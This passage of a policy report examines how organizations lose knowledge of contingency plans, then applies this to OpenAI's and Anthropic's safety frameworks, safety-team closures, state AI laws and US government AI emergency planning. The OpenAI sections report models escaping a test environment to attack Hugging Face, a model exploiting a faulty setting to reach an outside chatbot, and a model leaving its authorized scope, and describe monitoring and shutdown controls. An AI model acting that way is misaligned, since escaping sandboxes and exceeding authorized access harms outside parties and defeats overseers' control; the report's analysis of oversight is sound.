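| 6% (Thompson, high) | 48% | 11 months |
| 3% (Thompson, low) | 69% | 23 months |

Even the lower range may be too high. Thompson (2007) writes that the rate of forgetting "may well be zero". He collected new data from the National Archives that let him account for changes in what the yards were building. When a yard switches to a harder design, each ship takes more labor, and a researcher who doesn't know about the switch may mistake the extra hours for forgetting. *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, which uses data from inside a firm, likewise warns that missing variables can produce falsely high rates.

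The shipyard research did not settle whether departures caused the forgetting. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) say the evidence on turnover is mixed because earlier researchers knew how many workers had joined and left, but not how much experience each had. Two ambulance companies that each replace one paramedic have the same turnover rate, even if one loses a veteran and the other a beginner.

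David and Brachet used records for individual paramedics in Mississippi to analyze about 140,000 ambulance calls to injured patients between 2001 and 2005. They measured the total time crews took per call, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers sent the nearest available ambulance, so experienced crews did not systematically get the easier patients.

The ambulance companies that David and Brachet studied lost about 30 percent of their stock of experience every three months, leaving about a quarter after a year. Each quarter, a company kept 77 percent of the value of a paramedic's past experience if she stayed and about 37 percent if she left. If those rates hold for a year, 35 percent remains if she stays and 2 percent if she leaves. David and Brachet attribute about 62 percent of the forgetting to turnover, assuming that a complete beginner replaces an average paramedic. The rest was skill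 decay among people who stayed, so an office can lose a good deal of its skill even when nobody leaves.

When David and Brachet compared calls within the same area, the usual hiring and departure rates showed almost none of this. Counts of departures like Tenpas's could therefore miss a serious loss or exaggerate a minor one, since losing the person who wrote the plan may matter more than losing ten others.

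Losing a large share of experience can reduce performance by a much smaller share. Paramedics with 50 percent more experience were only about 40 seconds, or roughly 2 percent, faster on a call.

### Vacant posts in federal agencies

Research on American agencies has concentrated on posts that require Senate confirmation. Such a post counts as vacant until the Senate confirms someone, even if an acting official is doing the job. Piper and Lewis (2022), in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, point out that a vacancy in this sense differs from turnover. In Trump's first term, four people served as secretary of veterans affairs, including acting secretaries, but the post was vacant for only about four months. The top post at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration was vacant for the whole term, although the agency had the same leader throughout.

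Piper and Lewis used a 2020 survey in which federal executives rated their own agencies. Agencies whose top posts had been vacant for three to four years had ratings about one standard deviation lower than agencies with steady confirmed leadership.

In *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2025) compared performance scores for 142 agencies with the number of months each top post had been vacant between Trump's inauguration and June 2020. The scores, which ran from about −2 to 1.4, were based on executives' ratings of other agencies, mostly ones they worked with, because people may rate their own agency harshly if they resent the vacancy. The posts had been vacant for an average of 18 months out of a possible 42.

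The researchers controlled for several other explanations, including an agency's political leaning, its importance to the president and the skill of its workforce under Obama. Each year without a confirmed leader was still associated with a score 0.14 to 0.17 lower. A vacancy lasting all 42 months was associated with a score about 0.5 lower, or two-thirds of a standard deviation. Most of the drop came early in a vacancy, perhaps because staff and outsiders eventually start treating a long-serving acting leader as permanent.

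This evidence is weaker than the Brazilian evidence because nothing like a close election decided which posts stayed vacant. Poor performance may cause vacancies by making it harder for an agency to attract nominees. Only 9 percent of the executives completed the survey, and the pandemic at the time may have affected their opinions. Partisanship is less of a concern, because Republicans and Democrats broadly agreed on which agencies performed well.

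Richardson and colleagues' proposed explanation is especially relevant to plan owners. An acting leader expects to leave soon, so she avoids projects that take years, while her staff and outside partners hesitate to put effort into work that her successor may drop. Their example is Kathleen McGettigan, a career official who ran the Office of Personnel Management for the first half of 2021. The agency had a backlog of retirement claims, which staff processed by hand. Automating the work would have required the cooperation of hundreds of agencies, and she had no prospect of staying long enough to finish it.

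An acting leader might treat a contingency plan the same way. She may know it well and be able to start it in an emergency, yet put off a revision that would need several departments' agreement. If so, vacancies would harm the upkeep of plans more than their use.

Researchers will have less data on the departures of 2025. The Office of Personnel Management canceled its annual survey of federal employees that year, according to Best Places to Work, a site that ranks agencies as employers.

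### When turnover helps

The federal study also contains a result that favors turnover. Among agencies with equally long vacancies, each additional person who had held the top post was associated with a score about 0.09 to 0.12 higher. That would offset more than half of the drop linked to a year's vacancy.

Richardson and colleagues included this count mainly to separate turnover from vacancy, so it is not strong evidence that changing leaders improves an agency. The count starts at zero, so a higher number may partly mean that someone was doing the job at all. Presidents may also be quickest to replace people in agencies that are already well run. But the result is evidence against the assumption that frequent leadership changes are always harmful.

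Turnover can also help. In a 2018 presentation of the Brazilian study, Akhtari and colleagues listed the removal of entrenched officials as a possible benefit to weigh against the loss of knowledge. David and Brachet add that new technology makes old experience less valuable, so losing it does less harm. A newcomer may also bring useful experience from elsewhere, as Rachel Idowu of the NSC staff did from the 2014 Ebola response. New readers can find mistakes that a plan's writers have stopped noticing, such as the missing question about protective equipment in the 2016 pandemic playbook.

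The effect of turnover depends heavily on who replaces whom. Piper and Lewis cite research in which programs run by career professionals performed better than similar programs run by political appointees, so a vacancy that puts an experienced civil servant in charge may help. In Brazil's municipal schools, any new ideas from incoming staff did not make up for the disruption.

### Plans that are almost never used

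Shipbuilders and paramedics practice their jobs every week, but the staff responsible for a contingency plan may practice it once a year or never. In the forgetting model, *q*ₜ is therefore usually zero for contingency plans.

Suppose an office learns its plan only through exercises, each of which adds the same amount of knowledge, and keeps a share *λ* of that knowledge each month. After many years of annual exercises, what the office knows just before the next one is *λ*¹²/(1 − *λ*¹²) times what a single exercise teaches. With a monthly loss of 15 percent, that is about 0.17, so for part of every year the office has forgotten most of what it learned. With a loss of 6 percent, it is about 0.91. Holding two exercises a year, as many American hospitals must, raises these low points to 0.61 and 2.22. The second exercise more than doubles them because it also gives staff less time to forget.

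These results are not forecasts, because nobody has measured *λ* for an emergency plan. Laboratory research gives some reason to expect a high rate of loss. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a study of breaks of up to 114 days, reports considerable forgetting of procedures and almost none of tasks requiring continuous control, such as steering. Starting an emergency plan mostly means following procedures.

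On the other hand, much of a contingency plan is written down, and David and Brachet expect both skill decay and turnover to do more damage where a firm has failed to record its experience. A new official who finds a clear plan can learn it in an afternoon, while a shipyard would have to relearn its lost skills by building ships. But the official first has to know that the plan exists, which the forgetting model does not cover. The model also leaves out changes in the world, such as the fuel company's phone number that no longer works in the hospital example.

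Authority can also disappear all at once rather than by a fixed share each month. When a hospital loses the only person who may order an evacuation, nobody may order one until it appoints someone else, whereas an ambulance company that loses one of its fifty paramedics still answers its calls, perhaps slightly more slowly. The small average effect in Brazil's schools therefore doesn't show that turnover is harmless to a plan with one owner.

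Failures in routine work also show up in records, which gives managers a chance to respond. An ambulance company's records show slow responses, and test results show a bad year at a school. But when a night supervisor has never heard of the evacuation plan, nobody notices until the power fails or someone asks her about it.

Hospital inspectors already ask staff about their roles in the emergency plan. If the inspectors also recorded how long each person had held the job and whether that person had met their predecessor, researchers could measure, without waiting for an emergency, how much of a plan survives a change of staff.

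## Safety teams and fallback policies at OpenAI and Anthropic

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and what the company will do if those safeguards are missing. Like any fallback plan, it needs an owner. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, closed three safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed a fourth, the team it had once put in charge of its framework, but OpenAI denied this. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, kept an officer responsible for its policy but removed the policy's central promise.

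### How OpenAI's framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. These are the thresholds for cybersecurity:

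| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important software flaws | Secure the model, guard against misuse before release, and guard against misbehavior by the model itself before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |

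Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. If a model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a report on how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. It can recommend release, further testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. A board committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision.

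The advisory group cannot block anything. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and may make decisions without it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, urged OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the group. The existing arrangement does have the advantage that one person clearly has the authority to stop a release, whereas the health department and FEMA could not agree on who had authority in 2020. But that person also runs a business that loses money when a release is late.

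In the Critical row, "halt" is a clear instruction, but the framework doesn't describe the safeguards that would let work resume. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, pointed out this gap. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, so somebody had to finish the plan before then.

### Who was supposed to keep it current

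OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 2023, the first version, made the Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the framework, running evaluations, forecasting risks and reporting regularly to the advisory group. The 2025 version does not mention the team. It makes the advisory group responsible for the framework's design and implementation, in partnership with "the safety organization leader", and commits OpenAI to a review at least once a year.

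On paper, the framework had changed owners sixteen months before anyone argued about whether the team still existed. The new owner was a committee whose members had other jobs and served one-year terms. The framework allows leadership to reappoint members to keep knowledge in the group, so OpenAI saw the risk of turnover. A committee like this is better suited to judging a draft than to writing one, and the Preparedness team probably still did the drafting.

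The 2025 version also lowered the priority of safety drills in favor of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack OpenAI's safeguards to find weaknesses. Red-teaming is useful, but it does not replace drills. FEMA's 1980 evacuation exercise, for example, exposed gaps in procedure that no inspection of the bunkers would have revealed.

The Preparedness team had also lacked steady leadership. According to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, its first head was Aleksander Madry, a researcher from MIT. OpenAI later moved him to AI reasoning work, and other researchers left soon afterwards. In 2025 the company advertised for a new Head of Preparedness at a salary of $550,000. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. OpenAI had recently given a new coding model a High rating for cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.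 Scandinaro had been in the job for less than six months when the team closed, going by the Financial Times's date for the closure.

### The teams that closed

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to products. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams and put John Schulman, a co-founder, in charge of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Schulman left for Anthropic three months later.

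OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AI as capable as people. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 and explained in a farewell post how he was handing over the team's work. The economists would work for Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and the rest of the staff would join other teams. Brundage was passing some of the team's other projects to Joshua Achiam, who led a new team called Mission Alignment.

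OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which explained the company's purpose to employees and the public, lasted about sixteen months. OpenAI closed it in February 2026, moved its six or seven members elsewhere and made Achiam the company's chief futurist. By August Achiam had left too, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). No one else had been publicly named to take over the projects he inherited from Brundage.

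In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, announced his departure. His work included the evaluations that the framework requires. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

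| Team or post | Duties with a publicly named successor | Duties without one |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, closed May 2024 | Alignment research (Schulman, for three months) | Securing the promised computing power |
| AGI Readiness, closed October 2024 | Economic research (Chatterji) and some other projects (Achiam) | Brundage's own role as senior adviser |
| Mission Alignment, closed February 2026 | None | Explaining the company's purpose |
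| Head of safety systems, July 2026 | The whole post (Jain, at first as interim head) | None |
| Preparedness, July 2026 (disputed) | Oversight of the three tracked risks (Jain) | Leading the work on each risk, and on dangers outside the three |

Putting safety under research lets the safety team hear early what researchers plan to train and when, so it can ask for changes while they are still easy to make. But it also meant that Glaese had to weigh safety against the speed of research, because she was responsible for both. Andrea Hall was in a similar position after the 2018 merger at the White House, when her agenda covered both epidemics and nuclear weapons.

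### The dispute of August 2026

According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improvement, and that all of them reported to Jain. The spokesperson called her "our head of safety", without the word "interim".

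Constantin observes that both accounts describe subject leaders working in existing teams but disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists alongside them. It matters more whether anyone still assesses the risks together. The framework gives a reason to do so, since a model with strong hacking skills that can also work unsupervised for a long time might get around OpenAI's monitoring, and the company could then lose track of every other risk. A cybersecurity leader and whoever studies model behavior might each think this risk belongs to the other's subject.

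The framework also lists five lesser "research categories" that OpenAI should keep studying, including long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, and attempts by a model to undermine its safeguards. The spokesperson named none of these categories. Jain was presumably responsible for them, along with everything else in safety, but she had limited time.

OpenAI's statement also did not mention Scandinaro. Altman had said in February that Scandinaro would "lead our efforts to prepare for and mitigate these severe risks", and if he was still running a team, naming him would have been the simplest answer to the newspaper. The omission is weak evidence, because spokespeople leave things out for many reasons. A list of the people who reported to him on July 1 and on September 1 would settle most of the dispute.

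OpenAI was also losing people who did not work on safety. ETV Bharat lists its chief revenue officer, who was leaving after less than a year, and its former chief operating officer. It also reports that some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability. These departures make it less likely that OpenAI was deliberately targeting its safety staff, but a duty left without an owner would be just as hard to find.

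### Astra as a test

There were several chances to test these two readings in the second half of 2026. If OpenAI had lost the Preparedness team's work, we would expect it to have evaluated new models late or badly and struggled to act on the results, whereas the work should have continued if OpenAI had only rearranged the team.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 10 | Wired reports Heidecke's departure and the merger of safety with research |
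| July 11–13 | OpenAI's models escape a test environment and attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| End of July | OpenAI closes the Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model, Astra |
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause and promises to revise the framework |
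| September 1 | OpenAI names GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model, and begins releasing it two days later |
| September 20 | Another model gets limited internet access during training, and OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models |
| October 1 | Training resumes |
| November 18 | OpenAI confirms that it is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra |

The reorganization came too late to have caused the attack, though the first two dates suggest otherwise. On August 18, OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs and had not covered all work in which models used tools. That gap dated from Heidecke's time, when nobody doubted that the Preparedness team existed.

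#### The Critical finding

OpenAI clearly continued to evaluate its models after the team's reported closure in July. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes tests of Astra "over the past few days" and a conclusion reached the previous night. About a week after the reported closure, then, staff were testing a new model for the right danger, and their results reached someone who could act on them by the end of the next day. This is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic reading of the newspaper report. But cybersecurity was an easy test, because it had its own leader and was getting wide attention after the attack on Hugging Face.

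OpenAI only partly followed the framework, which requires a halt at the Critical level. It applied its strictest security rules to Astra, which left "a significant number of workloads" paused, but some Astra training and evaluation continued under the new rules. OpenAI could point out that in early August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, but this defense is awkward because another of its policies describes treating a model as over the threshold in exactly that situation. It could also argue that the new security rules were the missing Critical standard. That is reasonable, but it means OpenAI wrote the standard after it was already needed.

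OpenAI therefore seems to have missed its own deadline for updating the framework. It had expected to do so before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced the revision eleven days after it could no longer rule that level out. By then, the expanded monitoring was adding about 20 percent to the computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late September, weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for the new training practices as work in progress.

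The team's reported closure does not explain the delay. OpenAI had left the Critical response blank in April 2025, and the High rating in early 2026 was a warning that the next threshold might be close. The Preparedness team existed throughout that period and had a new head for the final six months. Like the American health department after its 2019 pandemic exercise, OpenAI had people in place who knew about the gap and did not close it in time.

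#### The pauses

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restarted the work piece by piece. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

These decisions came from outside the framework, whose triggers are levels of capability and which has no provision for a model attacking another company. (OpenAI has a separate response plan for safety incidents.) The pauses are good evidence that somebody was able and willing to stop expensive work, but not about the Preparedness team, because the chief executive had always had the power to stop it and a public scandal had given him a reason to do so.

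In September a research model contacted an outside chatbot by exploiting a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. This time OpenAI's own monitoring found the problem, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, The Insider's Russian report on the company's new controls.

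Those controls are a better fallback plan than the framework was. Under rules that OpenAI announced in August, a serious alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The night supervisor in the hospital example lacked this kind of authority. A newer system called Control Room can stop a model within 35 seconds, because the software that runs the model must keep renewing its permission to continue. If Control Room itself fails, every model it covers stops.

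Such a system depends much less on anyone's memory. A dangerous run can't continue just because a new employee hasn't read the framework. But someone must still decide which alerts are serious, update the monitors before models become too capable for them, and approve restarts. Those decisions require weighing several risks at once, which the Preparedness team used to do.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, the Wall Street Journal reported, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This is the best evidence for OpenAI's side of the dispute. Staff found a problem with the model's behavior that was not clearly the responsibility of any of the three subject leaders, and the company acted on it. No outside victim forced the decision, and withholding a flagship model is expensive for a company preparing to sell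 shares.

It still doesn't show who raised the alarm. The same people may have kept working together under Jain, Glaese's researchers may have done the tests, or the new monitoring may have produced most of the evidence. It is also impossible to tell whether an undivided team would have found the problem earlier. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure all autumn. A slow increase in biological capability, with no incident to draw press coverage, would be a much harder test of the new arrangement.

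The advisory group's position has become less certain. Under the 2025 framework, it reviews the relevant reports for every release the framework covers. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review at each stage from research to public release, but said only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The wording may just be loose, but if OpenAI means it literally, the group officially owns the framework but no longer has a guaranteed place in the decision. The framework requires OpenAI to document the reports the group receives and the group's reasoning, and lets employees ask for a summary, so people inside the company could check whether the group still reviews every covered release.

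Outsiders may eventually learn more, because on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations to assess its safety work from inside the company. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest training run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Another, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. He also quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing information that rests on conversations with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The usual way to find out who owns a duty is to ask the staff, so the answer may be among the harder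 findings to publish.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework gives much of the work to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who proposes changes to the policy, oversees how staff carry it out, and receives reports of violations. In October 2024 the job passed from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan. The handover was unusually easy because Anthropic announced it and McCandlish stayed at the company, where Kaplan could ask him questions.

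The most important promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was that the company would stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead committed to publishing safety roadmaps with its goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

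Kaplan told TIME that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. The argument has some force, because if the most careful company pauses alone, less careful companies set the pace and the careful company loses its influence over how the industry and governments treat the technology. Anthropic also argued that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had not made the rules it once hoped for.

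Critics replied that the promise had been valuable because it would bind the company when stopping became expensive. Competition was already intense when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, found the change understandable but told TIME it was a sign that methods for judging and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Whatever either side's motives, the text now lets the company that wants to continue judge how far ahead it is.

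OpenAI had added a narrower exception to its framework in April 2025. It allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, find that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic's revision was a proper re-adoption by the standards used for government plans. It is dated, the old text remains available for comparison, and the same office is responsible for the new one. A president who reads a shelter plan and cuts its budget has done something similar. An owner keeps a plan from being neglected, but may also conclude that the plan is too demanding.

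### What California and New York require

Both companies wrote their first frameworks voluntarily. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the law does not require a named plan owner or a minimum safety staff. A company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

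Closing a team would trigger that duty only if it changed the published framework. The California law therefore could not have settled the August dispute unless OpenAI had written the Preparedness team into its official framework under that law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that its separate Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

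The difference matters most at the top threshold. The legal document defines its highest level of cyber capability in almost the same words as the voluntary framework's Critical threshold. But its mitigation rules bar deployment of a model if the remaining risk is too high, while the order to halt development appears in the voluntary framework. OpenAI could revise that order without changing the document that California requires it to follow. Anthropic's pledge to pause was also in its voluntary document, because the company published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the voluntary promises a little legal force.

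The legal document has better provisions for keeping it up to date. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who may propose changes, and the company assesses the framework at least once a year. Heidecke's departure affected only one of those three posts.

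SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control must cause death or injury to qualify. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke that behavior. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test of hacking ability, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report it.

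New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires published frameworks, but shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. It is unclear from ITPro's report which law the state is relying on. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, California could ask for the advisory group's records from July and August, which would show who was assessing Astra and whether they still worked as a team.

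## Government plans for an AI emergency in the United States and Britain

An AI company can switch off its own model, but it needs a government to order power stations to disconnect from the internet or tell hospitals which computers to stop using. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil, Everett Smith, Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock, examines three emergencies for which the US government might need a plan. A powerful AI system could escape human control, a foreign actor could steal a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), or people could get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

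The United States already has leaders and plans for parts of all three. The FBI investigates theft, and the health department leads the medical response to a biological attack. President Obama's directive PPD-41 of July 2016 divides the response to cyberattacks among several agencies. The Justice Department pursues the attacker, mainly through the FBI. The Department of Homeland Security helps the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. If a runaway model broke into a chain of hospitals, these agencies could start work before anyone knew that an AI was responsible.

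PPD-41 does not cover what to do about the AI model itself. Someone would have to find out whose system it was, whether the developer could still switch it off, and whether copies were running elsewhere. Someone would also have to quickly settle any disagreement between the developer and the government about the danger.

### What the Biden administration left

President Biden's main instruction on the subject was Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. That week the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, a team inside its standards agency, to test models and write guidance. In October 2024 a national security memorandum made the institute the government's main point of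 contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing.

These measures were designed to find dangerous capabilities early, not to manage an emergency. The nearest thing to an emergency plan came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA held two exercises on AI security incidents in 2024. On January 14, 2025, six days before the inauguration, it published a playbook for companies and the government to share information about such incidents voluntarily.

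Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the revocation among his achievements and describes it as removing "overreaching and harmful" policies. The revocation did not name the 2024 memorandum, but Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda within 45 days. This was better than neglecting them, but the outcome for the 2024 memorandum is unclear.

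The loss of the reporting requirement probably mattered less in the summer of 2026 than it might seem. Under the old order, the government would already have had test results showing how well OpenAI's models could hack when they attacked Hugging Face that July. Those results would have helped it judge a warning, but the order would not have required OpenAI to report an attack in progress. The Commerce Department had also proposed a rule in 2024 to make the reports regular, but never finished it.

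### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The institute survived the revocation because the Commerce Department, rather than the order, had created it, and the department kept it. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, but he made the center the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, almost the same job that Biden's memorandum had given it.

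The testing also continued. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, and in September 2025 both described joint security tests with the renamed center. Lutnick had kept the institute's most useful function under a new name, so this re-adoption was fairly successful.

CAISI would be valuable in an emergency because its staff know the models and the people who build them. But it sits several levels below the president, inside an agency better known for measurement standards. It also has no power to order a company to do anything, so if a CAISI scientist concluded that a model was out of control, someone else would have to act.

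### The incident tasks in the AI Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, included a short section on incident response. The standards agency, including CAISI, was to work with industry so that emergency computer-security teams would have standards and equipment for AI incidents. CISA was to add AI to the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack, and to require the agencies' security chiefs to consult their AI chiefs. The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the director of national intelligence were to encourage companies to share information about weaknesses in AI systems. Elsewhere, the plan called for a center, led by Homeland Security, where operators of critical infrastructure could exchange warnings about AI threats.

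Each task had a responsible agency, which many contingency plans lack, but no task had a deadline. The clearest progress was on sharing information. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026), it directs agencies to strengthen cyber defenses that use AI and to coordinate with companies. A machine-written summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which its editors had not yet checked, adds that the order sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and secret benchmarks for testing models.

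A clearinghouse would do part of what the Action Plan proposed. It is unclear whether CISA finished revising its playbooks or whether the response teams got their equipment. But fifteen months after the plan came out, the White House was still asking an official to design a way for AI companies to warn the government of a breach, so it apparently considered any existing channel inadequate.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

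On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to keep those systems from accessing computer systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Their executives would meet regularly to agree on good practice. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

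The accord is mainly about prevention. Its reported terms do not name anyone to take charge if an audit fails or a model escapes.

Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, a lawyer who had run the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. He had been intelligence director for only two months, since August 3, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

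The force met for the first time on October 15 and adopted its charter, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, first reported. The work is divided among officials who all have other jobs:

| Task | Leader | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| The whole force | Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence |
| Carrying out the accord | Clayton and Sean Cairncross | Cairncross is national cyber director |
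| Reporting and response | Emil Michael | Technology chief at the Pentagon |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Head of the federal personnel office |
| Law enforcement | Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission |

CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports most of these assignments and adds that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, will lead a study of the risks, which the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology will produce. The study will cover cybersecurity, biological threats and control over models, which together include all three of Wasil's scenarios.

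#### Legal basis

Accounts of the force's legal basis conflict. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* traces it to Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on the day of the accord. But the order's full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, creates no task force. It tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and asks for a proposed legal definition within 60 days. The force therefore seems to rest on Trump's announcement and its own charter. According to UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*, which relays a German broadcaster's report, the White House released no official details of the force's powers, and journalists learned of the charter's contents from a copy.

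A president can ask his own officials to work together without a statute or an executive order. They can use the powers of their existing jobs, and Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The weak legal basis matters more when these officials disagree or leave, because there may be no public document establishing who has the final say or who takes over.

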